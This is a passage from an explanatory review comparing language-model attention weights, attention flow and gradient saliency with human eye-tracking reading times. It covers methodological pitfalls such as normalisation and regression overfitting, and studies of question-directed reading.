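The computer chooses the coefficients b₀ to b₁₄₄ that bring the predictions closest to the measured times. With so many coefficients, a close fit may not reflect any real relationship between the heads and reading times. In the three-word example, the formula 0.23 + 0.40 × head 1 − 0.09 × head 2 reproduces the gaze shares almost exactly, but other coefficients would do the same for a reader who looked longest at word 3. Similarly, 144 heads and a constant can usually reproduce any 145 reading times, including random ones.

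*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* therefore used fivefold cross-validation. The researchers fitted the coefficients on four fifths of the data, predicted the reading times in the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been tested. They measured accuracy as the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual times. To estimate chance performance, they shuffled the reading times within each passage 500 times and reran the analysis each time.

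A model can predict well above chance without having learned anything. When the researchers tested transformers with random parameters, the correlation was about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pre-trained models. Training therefore raised the variation explained from about 9 to 25 per cent. Untrained models can do this well partly because long words tend to be split into several tokens, and the study added up the weights of a word's tokens. Long words, which also take readers longer, therefore collected more attention even if the model spread its weights evenly.

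Cross-validated regression can show that the heads together carry information about reading times and that the relationship holds for new text. The regression coefficients come from the gaze data, not from the model's output projections, so they cannot show that the model combines its heads in the same proportions. When the researchers weighted all 144 heads of the fine-tuned models equally, the correlation was only 0.3.

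The coefficients of individual heads are even harder to interpret. If two heads have nearly identical weights, coefficients of 0.2 and 0.2 predict about as well as 0.4 and 0, or 5.4 and −5. A head can also have a large coefficient just because its weights correlate with word length, not because it is more closely related to how people understand the text.

### Word pieces and normalisation

When a model splits a word into pieces, researchers have to merge the pieces' scores. Suppose "token" and "ization" have scores of 0.04 and 0.02, and the next word is a single piece with a score of 0.05. Summing the scores ranks "tokenization" above the next word (0.06), while taking the mean (0.03) or the maximum (0.04) ranks it below.

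Studies have used all three methods. The multiple-choice study used the sum, Brandl and colleagues used the maximum, and Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, used the mean. A good argument for the sum is that total reading time also adds up the fixations on all parts of a word. But summing makes the attention score depend partly on word length, so a study that uses it especially needs a random-model baseline or a control for length.

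Most studies then divide each word's score by the total for its sentence or paragraph, and do the same with reading times, so that both become shares. If researchers normalise by sentence and then pool the words of many sentences, sentence length alone produces a correlation between the two, because the average share for both readers and the model is 0.2 in a five-word sentence and 0.05 in a 20-word sentence.

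The effect can even hide complete disagreement. For example, a two-word sentence might have gaze shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and attention shares of 0.4 and 0.6, while a four-word sentence has gaze shares of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 and attention shares in the reverse order. The correlation within each sentence is −1, but the Spearman correlation across all six words is 0.37.

Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences, which inflated the correlations because both shares are always 1 in them. Other short sentences cause the same problem to a lesser degree. For readers of an Agatha Christie novel, Bensemann and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.82 with the first layer of BERT. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, computed the correlation within each sentence of the same corpus and then averaged, getting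 figures around 0.5. The studies also differ in which readers they selected and how they merged word pieces, but pooling would produce a gap in this direction.

Normalising by paragraph avoids this and also keeps differences between sentences. A reader looking for an answer may spend most of the time on one sentence, and dividing by each sentence's total erases that difference. Gaze and attention should at least be normalised over the same unit. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a study of people reading chatbot answers, describes gaze as a share of the whole response but attention as a share of the sentence.

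Researchers also average over readers, which usually raises the correlation because individual quirks cancel out. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, found a correlation of 0.61 between a fine-tuned BERT and the averaged gaze of ZuCo's readers in the sentiment task. The mean correlation with individual readers was 0.41.

### One set of gaze data, two results

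The best-known disagreement in this field concerns how closely XLNet, a relative of BERT, matches gaze data that Sood and colleagues collected from people answering questions about film plots. According to Bensemann and colleagues, Sood's team found a non-significant correlation of −0.16 between XLNet's last layer and gaze. Bensemann's team found correlations of 0.428 and 0.327 for the same layer on the two parts of the same data.

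The figure of −0.16 measures something else. Sood and colleagues first computed how far the attention shares diverged from the gaze shares in each document:

divergence = sum over words of (gaze share) × log(gaze share / attention share)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical. In the three-word example it is 0.09 for head 1 and 0.16 for the mean of both heads. They then correlated the divergence with the number of XLNet models, out of nine, that answered the question about the document correctly. The correlation of −0.16 therefore measures whether models that attend more like people also answer better. Nearly all the XLNet models were right nearly all the time, so there was little variation for any correlation to reflect.

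| | Sood and colleagues | Bensemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities correlated | Divergence from gaze and number of correct models | Attention share and share of reading time |
| Unit | 32 documents | Words |
| XLNet | Fine-tuned on the questions | Pre-trained only |
| Weights | Last layer, maximum | Last layer, mean |
| Normalisation | Document | Sentence |
| Spearman correlation | −0.16 (p = 0.381) | 0.428 and 0.327 |

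The two results do not contradict each other. Bensemann and colleagues suspected that normalisation explained the difference, so they repeated their analysis, normalising by paragraph instead of by sentence. The correlations with gaze were no longer significant, and many of their correlations for other models became much weaker. Some of the agreement they report therefore depends on sentence normalisation, and sentence length may account for part of that agreement.

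Wu and colleagues instead attribute the discrepancy to the difference between taking the maximum in the last layer and taking the mean in the first. The layer cannot be the reason in this case, because 0.428 and 0.327 also come from the last layer. For XLNet, the last layer did slightly better than the first, which reached 0.369 and 0.287. Using the maximum may have contributed, since Bensemann and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the mean gave more stable results across datasets.

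### Last-layer means against attention flow

Brandl and colleagues compared several reductions on the same texts. They took the sentences from ZuCo's sentiment and relation search tasks and averaged total reading times over all readers. They used BERT, the similar encoder RoBERTa, and T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder. They also trained two much smaller networks from scratch on the two tasks.

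One baseline was the E-Z Reader simulation, run 1,000 times with word predictabilities from a simple model that uses only the four preceding words. A second baseline used only how rare each word is in a large collection of British English. The table gives the Spearman correlations with reading time over all words.

| Score | Film reviews | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.51 |
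| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| BERT, flow from the first layer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa, flow from the last layer | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| BERT, mean of the last layer | 0.14 | 0.11 |

BERT's attention seems to have almost nothing in common with human reading when words are scored by the last layer's mean weights. Attention flow matches human reading about as well as E-Z Reader does, slightly worse on the film reviews and slightly better on the relation search. Word rarity does just as well on the reviews, so a correlation of 0.62 does not require any deep similarity between BERT and a reader.

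The high correlation between attention flow and gaze probably comes from the first layer's weights, which flow preserves and the last-layer mean leaves out. Brandl and colleagues conclude instead that a comparison has to capture how information moves through the layers, but their figures support the simpler explanation, because flow from the first layer alone does practically as well as flow from the last. In a single layer, flow is just the mean weights plus each token's link to itself. When flow is averaged over all attending tokens, that link adds the same amount to every word, so the ranking doesn't change. Morger and colleagues' results also support the first-layer explanation. In English, Dutch, German and Russian, the first layer's mean usually matched gaze about as well as flow did, while the last layer's was weaker.

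### Whether a weight measures importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began the debate over whether attention weights show which words a model relies on. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains an output, moving the attention to quite different words should change the output. They tested this on trained recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention layer. They first shuffled the attention weights at random. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights for many texts, so the original weights were only one of several possible explanations for the same output.

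In the same year, Serrano and Smith found attention weights to be very noisy indicators of importance, as Wu and colleagues summarise their work.

The reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. The alternative weights might be ones that no trained model would ever produce. The search also started afresh for every text, which gave it far more freedom than a model has, since a model must use the same parameters for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention:

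loss = (difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

The number λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention.

This test also has difficulties. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that the second model must also repeat the first one's mistakes, which severely limits the attention patterns it can find. If it finds a different pattern, that may be a second valid explanation, because a review can contain several words that each reveal the verdict. Whether such models exist also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the method from text classification to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention patterns on those tasks.

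The objection to using attention weights to measure a word's importance is stronger for transformers than these experiments suggest, because a weight's effect also depends on the values and later layers. Brandl and colleagues tested this directly with input reduction. They ranked the words of each sentence by a score, fed them one at a time, highest first, to a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose. If the score is a good measure of importance, the probability should rise after only a few words.

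The scores from the two small networks did best. Brandl and colleagues computed these scores by passing each network's decision back through its layers and dividing it among the words. Attention flow did worse, although it agreed much better with gaze. Human reading times did about as well as E-Z Reader on the film reviews and were second only to the small networks on the relation search. Adding the rarest words first was worse than adding words at random.

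The small networks had an advantage because they concentrated their scores. On the film reviews, one of them spread its scores about as widely as if it had divided them evenly among four or five words. The equivalent was 11 words for human gaze and 12 for BERT's attention flow, and the maximum was 17. Readers have to take in most of a sentence even when a couple of words would be enough to answer the question. Scores can therefore resemble gaze because they are spread widely, and may not resemble it at all if they pick out the decisive words.

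### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency measures importance without using attention weights. It asks how strongly the model's output reacts to a small change in a word's input vector:

saliency of word j = size of ∂f/∂xⱼ

Here f is the model's score for the correct answer and xⱼ is the vector of word j. If the vector were a single number and raising it by 0.01 raised the score by 0.03, the saliency would be 3. Since the vector has many entries, researchers compute a value for each and combine them, for example by adding their absolute values. The result reflects the whole computation from input to output, including the value vectors, output projections and feed-forward networks that attention weights leave out.

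Hollenstein and Beinborn reported in 2021 that reading times agree better with saliency than with attention. Mouratidi and Poesio cite this finding as a reason to consider saliency more cognitively plausible. According to Wu and colleagues, Hollenstein and Beinborn hid each word of a sentence in turn, measured how strongly the model's prediction of that word depended on the others, and added up the results. Wu and colleagues object that a reader sees the whole sentence, not a series of copies with one word missing from each. They gave the model the complete sentence and the same task as the readers, then computed saliency for its decision. On the film reviews, the correlation with gaze was 0.24 for a BERT model with random parameters and 0.55 for a pre-trained one.

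Saliency's advantage over attention largely depends on which layer the attention weights come from. Hollenstein and Beinborn used the mean weights of the last layer. When Morger and colleagues added the first layer and attention flow, saliency was no longer clearly ahead for models trained on a single language. In the multilingual model, it still led by more than 0.1 for German and for one of the two English corpora.

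Better evidence for saliency comes from tests that do not involve gaze. *AdapLeR* (2022) fine-tuned BERT on only the highest-scoring words in each text, scored by either saliency or attention. The model performed better with the words chosen by saliency.

Saliency is also limited because it measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the word. If a review contains "dreadful" and the model already gives its classification a probability near 1, slightly changing that word's vector may barely change the output, even though the classification depends on the word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that newer attribution methods may be better.

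### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The disagreement has narrowed but not ended. Mouratidi and Poesio wrote in 2025 that any attention method is "only a proxy" for what the model represents, but that weights may still help describe a model's internal behaviour even if they do not explain a particular prediction. Researchers are still working on better word scores. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), for instance, again uses maximum flow.

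Other researchers switch off heads in the model, as Nam and colleagues did in 2025 and Chowdhury in 2026. This gives direct evidence of what the model depends on, but it produces a score for each head rather than each word, so the scores can't be compared with word-by-word reading times.

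## How closely attention weights match eye movements in ordinary reading

In encoders such as BERT, the words that receive the most attention in the first layer tend to be the ones people look at longest. The correlations in ordinary reading are mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 when researchers average the gaze of many readers. They are much lower for individual readers, and lower for the one recent decoder compared in the same way.

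### A survey of 31 models

Bensemann and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, covering 31 variants of 11 types of model. They left out decoders such as GPT-2, because early words in a decoder cannot attend to later ones, and did not fine-tune any models. The gaze data came from six sources, including an Agatha Christie novel (GECO), short passages from news, magazines and fiction (Provo), and ZuCo. The table gives Spearman correlations between total reading time and the first layer's mean attention weights for some of the models.

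| Model | Novel (GECO) | Short passages (Provo) | ZuCo, normal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 0.816 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
| DeBERTa, version 2 | 0.824 | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| ALBERT, version 2 | 0.748 | 0.492 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa | 0.709 | 0.523 | 0.537 |
| XLNet | 0.678 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, had the highest correlation in seven of the nine datasets. The first layer matched gaze best in 66.2 per cent of cases. When another layer did better, the first layer's correlation was only 0.055 lower on average. Most of these exceptions were multilingual or compact models.

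Model size made no reliable difference to how closely attention matched eye movements. BERT base (110 million parameters) and BERT large (340 million) had very similar correlations. Bensemann and colleagues also compared each variant with the next smallest of its type and found no significant trend (p = 0.09), though such a test could miss a small effect.

Training mattered more. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer on more data and dropped one of BERT's two training tasks. Its correlations with gaze were lower than BERT's in every dataset. RoBERTa and most of BERT's other full-sized descendants outperform BERT on many language benchmarks, but only DeBERTa matched gaze nearly as well as BERT did. Among these models, a closer match with gaze therefore did not indicate better performance.

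Pooling words from sentences of different lengths raises these correlations, but it affects the models' ranking less because they all processed the same sentences.

### An encoder and a decoder on the same sentences

Mouratidi and Poesio replicated the result for BERT and also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder model. They used the 300 sentences from ZuCo's normal reading task. They ran the pre-trained versions of both models and gave each an instruction similar to the readers' before every sentence. They then compared the word scores with five gaze measures, including first fixation duration and total reading time, and with a sixth that combined the five. The table gives the average correlations.

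| Word score | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weights, best layer | 0.69 (first layer) | 0.40 (second layer) |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Llama's attention still carries some information about reading. Mouratidi and Poesio held back a fifth of the data and predicted its gaze measures from word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word was a function word. Adding Llama's raw attention improved the predictions, which then explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Predictions that used BERT's attention flow explained about 50 per cent.

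One possible reason for the gap is that attention in a decoder runs only backwards, which favours early words. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over all the words it can reach. In a five-word sentence, the first word puts all its weight on itself, the second puts half on each of the first two, and so on. On average, the five words then receive weights of 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, so the first scores 11 times as high as the last. Putting a 20-word instruction before the sentence would reduce this ratio to between five and six. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected for position when they computed Llama's attention flow, but not for the raw weights, so 0.40 may understate the agreement. Attention flow still matched poorly after the correction, and they suspect that the correction also weakened the useful part of the signal.

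A second possible explanation is the training objective. Mouratidi and Poesio argue that BERT's task of filling in hidden words is closer to comprehension than Llama's task of predicting the next one. They also found that Llama's attention correlated more strongly with surprisal than with any other word property, whereas BERT's correlated mainly with length, frequency and word type. Since reading times depend heavily on length and frequency, this difference would make BERT's attention match them better.

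Llama is also about 70 times as large as the BERT model in this comparison, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and architecture. The paired models in *Seq vs Seq* would allow a cleaner test because they have the same training data and similar sizes, although the encoder and decoder in each pair still differ in direction and training objective.

Size is an unlikely explanation, because Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* that larger decoders matched eye movements better. They compared GPT-2 Large and four sizes of LLaMA with 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English who read five science articles. For each person, they counted how often the eyes jumped from a word to each earlier word, rather than measuring reading times. They used linear regression to predict these counts from all the heads in a layer,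 then divided the variance this explained by the variance that a group of readers' average explained in an individual's counts. For native speakers, this ratio rose from 35 per cent for GPT-2 Large to 53 per cent for the smallest LLaMA and 64 per cent for the largest.

These percentages are relative to the group average, which explained only 15.6 per cent of the variance for a native reader, so the largest LLaMA explained about 10 per cent. That model also has 64 heads per layer, compared with 32 in the smallest, which gives the regression more coefficients to adjust. With more than 7,000 word pairs per reader, the extra coefficients would by chance account for only about three points of the rise from 53 to 64. Gao and colleagues let the regression weight each head separately, so the result also suggests that a decoder's heads can contain information about eye movements that is lost when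 the heads are averaged.

### Why early layers match best

First-layer weights depend only on the words and their positions, so their agreement with gaze cannot come from understanding context. But readers look longer at long and rare words whatever the sentence means, so the first layer can still predict a good part of reading time. Mouratidi and Poesio give a similar explanation, and add that the eyes can start to move on before a reader has fully identified a word.

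The results for ALBERT, a compact model that uses the same parameters in every layer, show that this explanation is incomplete. Bensemann and colleagues found virtually identical correlations from its first layer to its last, even though its vectors contain a lot of context by the last layer. Context in the vectors therefore does not prevent attention from matching gaze, so the low correlations in BERT's later layers must also depend on what the heads in those layers have learned to do.

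Some researchers suggest that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the stages of human reading, with early layers resembling word recognition and later ones resembling the integration of meaning. If so, BERT's first layer should match first fixation duration better than total reading time. In Mouratidi and Poesio's data, however, the first layer's correlation hardly varied across the six gaze measures (mean 0.69, standard deviation 0.02).

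In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with the layers' output vectors instead of attention weights. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual decoder with 24 layers. For each layer, they predicted a word's reading time from all 2,048 numbers in its vector, penalizing large coefficients to limit overfitting. They compared these predictions with ones from surprisal, a single number per word. Both also used standard properties of the words. The table shows how much surprisal (first number) and the best layer (second number) reduced the mean squared error on new text, in squared milliseconds.

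| Texts | First fixation duration | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Provo) | 2.3 / 17.9 | 40.0 / 57.2 | 291 / 198 |
| English (MECO) | 11.1 / 27.7 | 51.0 / 139.9 | 605 / 915 |
| Greek (MECO) | 3.8 / 4.7 | 275.8 / 158.9 | 1,080 / 914 |
| Hebrew (MECO) | 5.0 / 18.3 | 51.0 / 21.0 | 622 / 1,432 |
| Russian (MECO) | 18.7 / 21.9 | 88.7 / 3.6 | 620 / 438 |
| Turkish (MECO) | 2.6 / −3.7 | 186.9 / −14.1 | 1,643 / 973 |

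On the Provo texts, the second layer predicted both early measures better than surprisal did, while surprisal predicted total reading time better. Tsipidi and colleagues see this as the general pattern, but it has many exceptions. Surprisal predicted gaze duration better in all four languages other than English, and the layers' vectors predicted total reading time better in Hebrew and in the other set of English texts. For Turkish, adding the vectors worsened the predictions of both early measures. A model trained only on Turkish gave similar results, so weak multilingual training is probably not the cause.

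The results also varied widely between the ten parts of the data used for testing, and the vectors had an advantage because the table reports the best of 24 layers. The best layer for total reading time was the second or third in four of the six rows, but it should have been deeper if later layers corresponded to later stages of reading. The results fit the simpler explanation that early layers preserve information about individual words, which affects every reading measure.

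Computing surprisal from each layer separately gives better evidence for an ordering. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 decoders by feeding the vectors of inner layers directly into the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into word probabilities. For ZuCo's normal reading task, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of gaze duration more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. The order reversed for slower tasks. In the maze task, participants choose which of two words continues a sentence, so they must fit each word into its context before going on. On one set of stories, the last fifth of the layers did about 20 times better than the first fifth at predicting response times in this task. A refined version of the method reduced this to a factor of four.

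Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that the inner layers of large models predict reading at least as well as small models do. Earlier researchers, who took surprisal only from the last layer, had concluded that large models are less human-like.

The difference is much smaller between two measures taken from the same eye movements. In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) computed surprisal at every layer of 12 recent decoders with 4 to 72 billion parameters and compared it with the gaze of people reading English as a foreign language. They then averaged the depth of the layers, weighting each layer by how much it improved the predictions. Among readers with large vocabularies, this average was deeper for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models, but only by 5 per cent of the model's depth. Because the average was near the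 middle of the model for both measures, the early-layer advantage for surprisal does not mean that the first layer is best, as it is when BERT's attention weights are matched to gaze.

### Reading times from a model without attention

Mamba is a language model that works through a text in order and keeps a running memory instead of computing attention weights. In simplified form, each layer updates its memory as follows:

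new memory = a^Δ × old memory + Δ × b × input

Here a is a learned number between 0 and 1, b depends on the current token, and Δ is the time step, which the layer computes for each token. If a is 0.5, a time step of 0.1 keeps 93 per cent of the memory. A time step of 2 keeps only 25 per cent and gives the current token 20 times as much influence as a step of 0.1 does. The time step can be seen as the time the model spends on a word, although the computer takes equally long for every token.

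*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) compared Mamba's time steps with human reading times. In one dataset, 181 people read stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next word. The best layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model explained 22 per cent of the variance in reading times, about the same as GPT-2's surprisal (21 per cent).

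The relationship was much weaker for eye movements. In the OneStop recordings of 180 people, the best layer explained only 3 per cent of the variance in gaze duration and 1 per cent of the variance in the time from a reader's first fixation on a word until the eyes moved past it to the right. Even so, 61 of the model's 64 layers improved predictions of gaze duration after the researchers accounted for word length, frequency, position and GPT-2's surprisal.

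A model therefore does not need attention to produce a signal related to reading times. Whether Mamba's signal is as good as attention weights is unknown, because Yamamoto and colleagues did not test a transformer's attention on the same data. They also do not know why the time steps predict reading times. In a smaller Mamba model, the layers that best predicted the key-press times were not especially good at predicting eye movements. One possible reason they mention is that people pressing a key have to rely on memory for earlier words because they cannot look back, as they could when reading a full page.

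One explanation would cover both kinds of model. Any system trained to predict text has to treat common, expected words differently from rare, informative ones, which people read more slowly. Many quantities inside such a system could therefore correlate with reading times, whether or not they are related to attention.

### Languages and individual readers

Morger and colleagues found that the match between BERT's first layer and gaze also holds in Dutch, German and Russian. The strongest correlations were about 0.8 in German and about 0.5 in Russian and in the Dutch and English versions of the same novel. The German texts were passages from biology and physics textbooks, which have much longer words than the novel. Morger and colleagues concluded that the differences came more from the texts than from the languages, because results differed more between two sets of English texts than between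 the English and Dutch versions of the novel.

Brandl and Hollenstein (2022), in *Every word counts*, kept the type of text constant by using MECO, a multilingual corpus in which people read 12 encyclopedic texts in their own language and 12 in English. For 13 languages, they correlated each reader's gaze with attention in the first layer of multilingual BERT, sentence by sentence, and averaged the results. The correlations ranged from 0.27 for English to 0.57 for Greek. XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, also had its lowest correlation in English (0.37) and its highest in Greek (0.66).

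The differences almost disappeared when the same people read English. The Greek speakers' average fell from 0.57 to 0.33, and every non-native group with data averaged between 0.30 and 0.34. If Greek speakers generally read in a way that resembles BERT's attention, some of their lead should have carried over to English. The cause is more likely to be the Greek texts, how the model splits Greek words, or how people read their native language. Researchers can now test this more widely, since MECO has grown to 22 languages and 1,189 native speakers, according to the survey *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026).

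Attention weights match individual readers' eye movements far less closely than they match the average across readers. On the English version of the Agatha Christie novel, Brandl and Hollenstein found a correlation of 0.26 for multilingual BERT, whereas Bensemann and colleagues reported 0.753. Bensemann's team averaged over readers and pooled words from different sentences, both of which raise correlations.

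The match was closer for people who read more thoroughly, skipping fewer words. Among people reading their native language, the correlation between a reader's skipping rate and their agreement with BERT was −0.41. Part of this effect may be mechanical, because all skipped words have the same reading time, zero, while the model gives every word some attention. Frequent skipping therefore leaves fewer differences in reading time for the model to match.

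Attention resembles the gaze of less proficient readers more closely, which may be because skilled readers skip more words. On the English texts, native speakers' gaze had the lowest correlation with attention, at 0.26. Across all readers of these texts, those with higher vocabulary test scores tended to match BERT less well (a correlation of −0.42).

Gao and colleagues also found that every model they tested was closer to non-native than to native readers, and took this as a sign that the models' grasp of language is still imperfect. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Three fixed patterns, in which each word points to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word or to itself, explained 9 per cent of the variance in eye movements for non-native readers and 5 per cent for native ones. Many attention heads follow the same patterns, so a model can resemble non-native readers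 without sharing their difficulties with the text.

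## Reading a passage to answer a question

People who know the question before they read a passage read it faster, skip more words and spend longer on the lines that help them answer. After a transformer is fine-tuned on questions paired with passages, its deeper layers give more weight to the words that matter for the answer. One large eye-tracking study found both effects with the same passages and attributed them to people and models directing attention to where it helps with the task. There is good evidence for both effects but weaker evidence for this shared explanation.

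### Question and passage in one input

The models in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, which Zou, Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, received passage and question as one sequence. It consisted of the CLS token, the passage, a separator, the question joined to one of four possible answers, and another separator. In an encoder, every token attends to the whole sequence, so each head's weights form a square table. Leaving out the separators, the table divides into these blocks:

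| Attending token | Weights on the passage | Weights on the question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | CLS-to-passage | CLS-to-question |
| Passage tokens | Within the passage | Passage-to-question |
| Question and answer tokens | Question-to-passage | Within the question |

The blocks differ greatly in size. With 300 passage tokens, 30 question and answer tokens and three special tokens, each head computes 110,889 weights. Of these, 90,000 link passage tokens to one another, 9,000 run in each direction between the passage and the question, and only 300 run from CLS to the passage. A score that averages over all attending tokens would therefore mostly reflect how the passage words attend to each other.

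The two blocks between passage and question also measure different things. Question-to-passage attention shows how much the question tokens draw from each passage word. Each question token's weights sum to 1, so more weight on one passage word leaves less for the others, much as a reader with limited time who spends longer on one word has less time for the rest. Passage-to-question attention shows how much each passage word's vector draws from the question. Each passage word has its own weights that sum to 1, so every passage word could put 40 per cent of its weight on the question at once. A high value does not make the word important for the answer.

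Zou and colleagues compared gaze only with the CLS-to-passage weights, not with either of these blocks, because the model computes its answer from the CLS token. The other transformer comparisons in this section do not isolate passage-to-question attention either. Sood and colleagues took the largest weight for each token without separating the blocks, and Mouratidi and Poesio averaged over the words of the sentence and the instruction together.

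Passage-to-question attention can still influence the CLS weights indirectly, but only after the first layer. In the first layer of BERT, the CLS vector is the same for every input, so its query is too. The key of a passage word depends only on the word and its position. For any two passage words a and b:

weight of a / weight of b = exp(score of a − score of b)

Neither score depends on the question. A longer question reduces the weights of all passage words by the same factor, so the balance between them stays the same. From the second layer on, the question can change this balance in two ways. The CLS vector may have collected information from the question, which changes its query, or the passage words may have collected it by attending to the question, which changes their keys.

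### Reading 800 passages with a question in mind

Zou and colleagues took 800 passages of 117 to 456 words from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese schools. Each passage came with one multiple-choice question. They classed 520 of the questions as local, meaning they were about a cause, a fact or an inference from specific details. The other 280 were global questions about the theme, the best title or the author's purpose.

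In the main experiment, 25 Chinese students with good English answered each question. They read the question, pressed a key to see the passage, and pressed it again to see the question with its four options. They could spend up to two minutes on the passage, but the bonus for a correct answer fell from 1.5 to 0.5 yuan as they took longer. They took 42 seconds on average, or 457 words per minute, which is almost twice the normal speed of native readers. They answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly.

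The students could not have done this by looking for words from the question. The longest string of words shared by a question and its passage averaged only 1.8 words. A simple program that chose the option whose words looked most like those of the passage was right 25.6 per cent of the time, and one that compared word meanings was right 27.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

To find out which words mattered, the researchers asked at least 26 other people per passage to mark up to five words that helped answer the question. Another person then tried to answer from those words alone, and the researchers discarded the selection if that person failed. A word's question relevance is the share of the remaining selections that include it. If 20 selections remain and 15 include a word, its relevance is 0.75. One reviewer objected that more than five words might matter. Pooling the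 selections reduces this problem, since on average 21 words per passage had some relevance for local questions and 26 for global ones.

Readers spent more time on words relevant to the question, even after the researchers accounted for the words' length, frequency, surprisal and position on the screen. Only a few lines of each passage were relevant, and readers spent extra time on the most relevant line. For global questions, the relevant words tended to be near the beginning of the passage, and readers spent more time there than for local questions.

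Relevance affected how often readers returned to a word more than it affected gaze duration, the time they spent on the word when they first read it. The analysis of rereading left out words that readers never returned to, so it shows how relevance affects the number of returns, but not whether readers go back at all. All gaze measures came only from people who answered correctly, which probably favours those who found the relevant lines.

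Three further experiments used 96 of the questions and 20 new readers each.

| Readers | Order of questions | Words per minute | Influence of question relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native, 25 per question | One type at a time | 457 | Strongest |
| Non-native | Types mixed | 298 | Weaker |
| Native | Types mixed | 506 | Weaker still |
| Non-native, question shown only after reading | Types mixed | 225 | Not significant |

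Both effects depend on knowing the question. Relevant words tend to be long content words, which take longer to read anyway, so readers who did not know the question served as a control. For them, relevance did not predict reading time, and they spent no more extra time on the beginning of a passage when its question was global than when it was local.

Mixing the question types slowed readers down and weakened the effects of the task. When a session had only one type of question, readers had evidently learned where to look. For example, someone who has just answered ten questions about titles can expect the opening to help with the next one.

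Native readers answered about as well as non-native readers, but relevance to the question affected their reading time less. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process easy text so efficiently that they need no extra time for relevant information, and that they may prioritize it through covert attention. They cite earlier work in which relevance mattered less for readers who had a larger working memory or knew the topic. Eye tracking cannot confirm the role of covert attention. The passages were written for learners, so relevance might affect native readers more in texts they find difficult.

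### Early and late reading, shallow and deep layers

Zou and colleagues then examined the attention weights of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on RACE, these models answered an average of 73 per cent of the questions correctly, close to the students' 78 per cent. The weights from the CLS token varied with word features such as length and frequency in the shallow layers, and with each word's relevance to the question in the deep layers of the fine-tuned models. The researchers see a parallel with human reading, where basic features of the text affect the first pass and relevance to the question has its main effect later.

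The parallel makes sense in one respect, because neither a reader nor a model can fully judge a sentence's relevance at the start. Whether a sentence helps to find the best title depends on the rest of the text. A reader who first reaches a line does not know whether a better clue will follow, but knows more of the passage when returning to it. The passage vectors in a deep layer similarly contain information from the whole passage and the question.

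But part of the order in the models follows from their design. The question cannot affect how CLS divides its attention weight among passage words in the first layer, so any effect of relevance has to appear in later layers. Readers know the question before they start the passage, so they could linger on a relevant word the first time they reach it.

Text features also affect human readers and models differently. In the main experiment, word features influenced first reading and rereading to a similar degree. They influenced rereading more for native readers with local questions and for readers without a question. Fine-tuning made the models' deep layers less sensitive to text features and more sensitive to relevance, according to the reply to the reviewers. Relevance therefore adds to the effect of word features when people reread, but partly replaces it in the models' deep layers.

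The parallel also rests on two separate analyses, one relating relevance to eye movements and the other relating relevance to layers. A direct test would check whether shallow layers best predict gaze duration and deep layers best predict rereading. In ordinary reading, BERT's first layer matched early and late gaze measures about equally well, so there is little reason to expect this pattern.

### Task optimisation as an explanation

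Zou and colleagues argue that people and models distribute attention similarly because both have adapted it to performing well on the task. Their models never received gaze data, yet the attention weights predicted reading times. Fine-tuned models predicted them better than pre-trained ones only when readers knew the question, and in the main experiment only for local questions. Simpler models were worse at both answering questions and predicting reading times. The Stanford Attentive Reader, a recurrent network that weights each passage word by its similarity to the question, answered 47.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and its weights correlated with reading times at only about 0.1.

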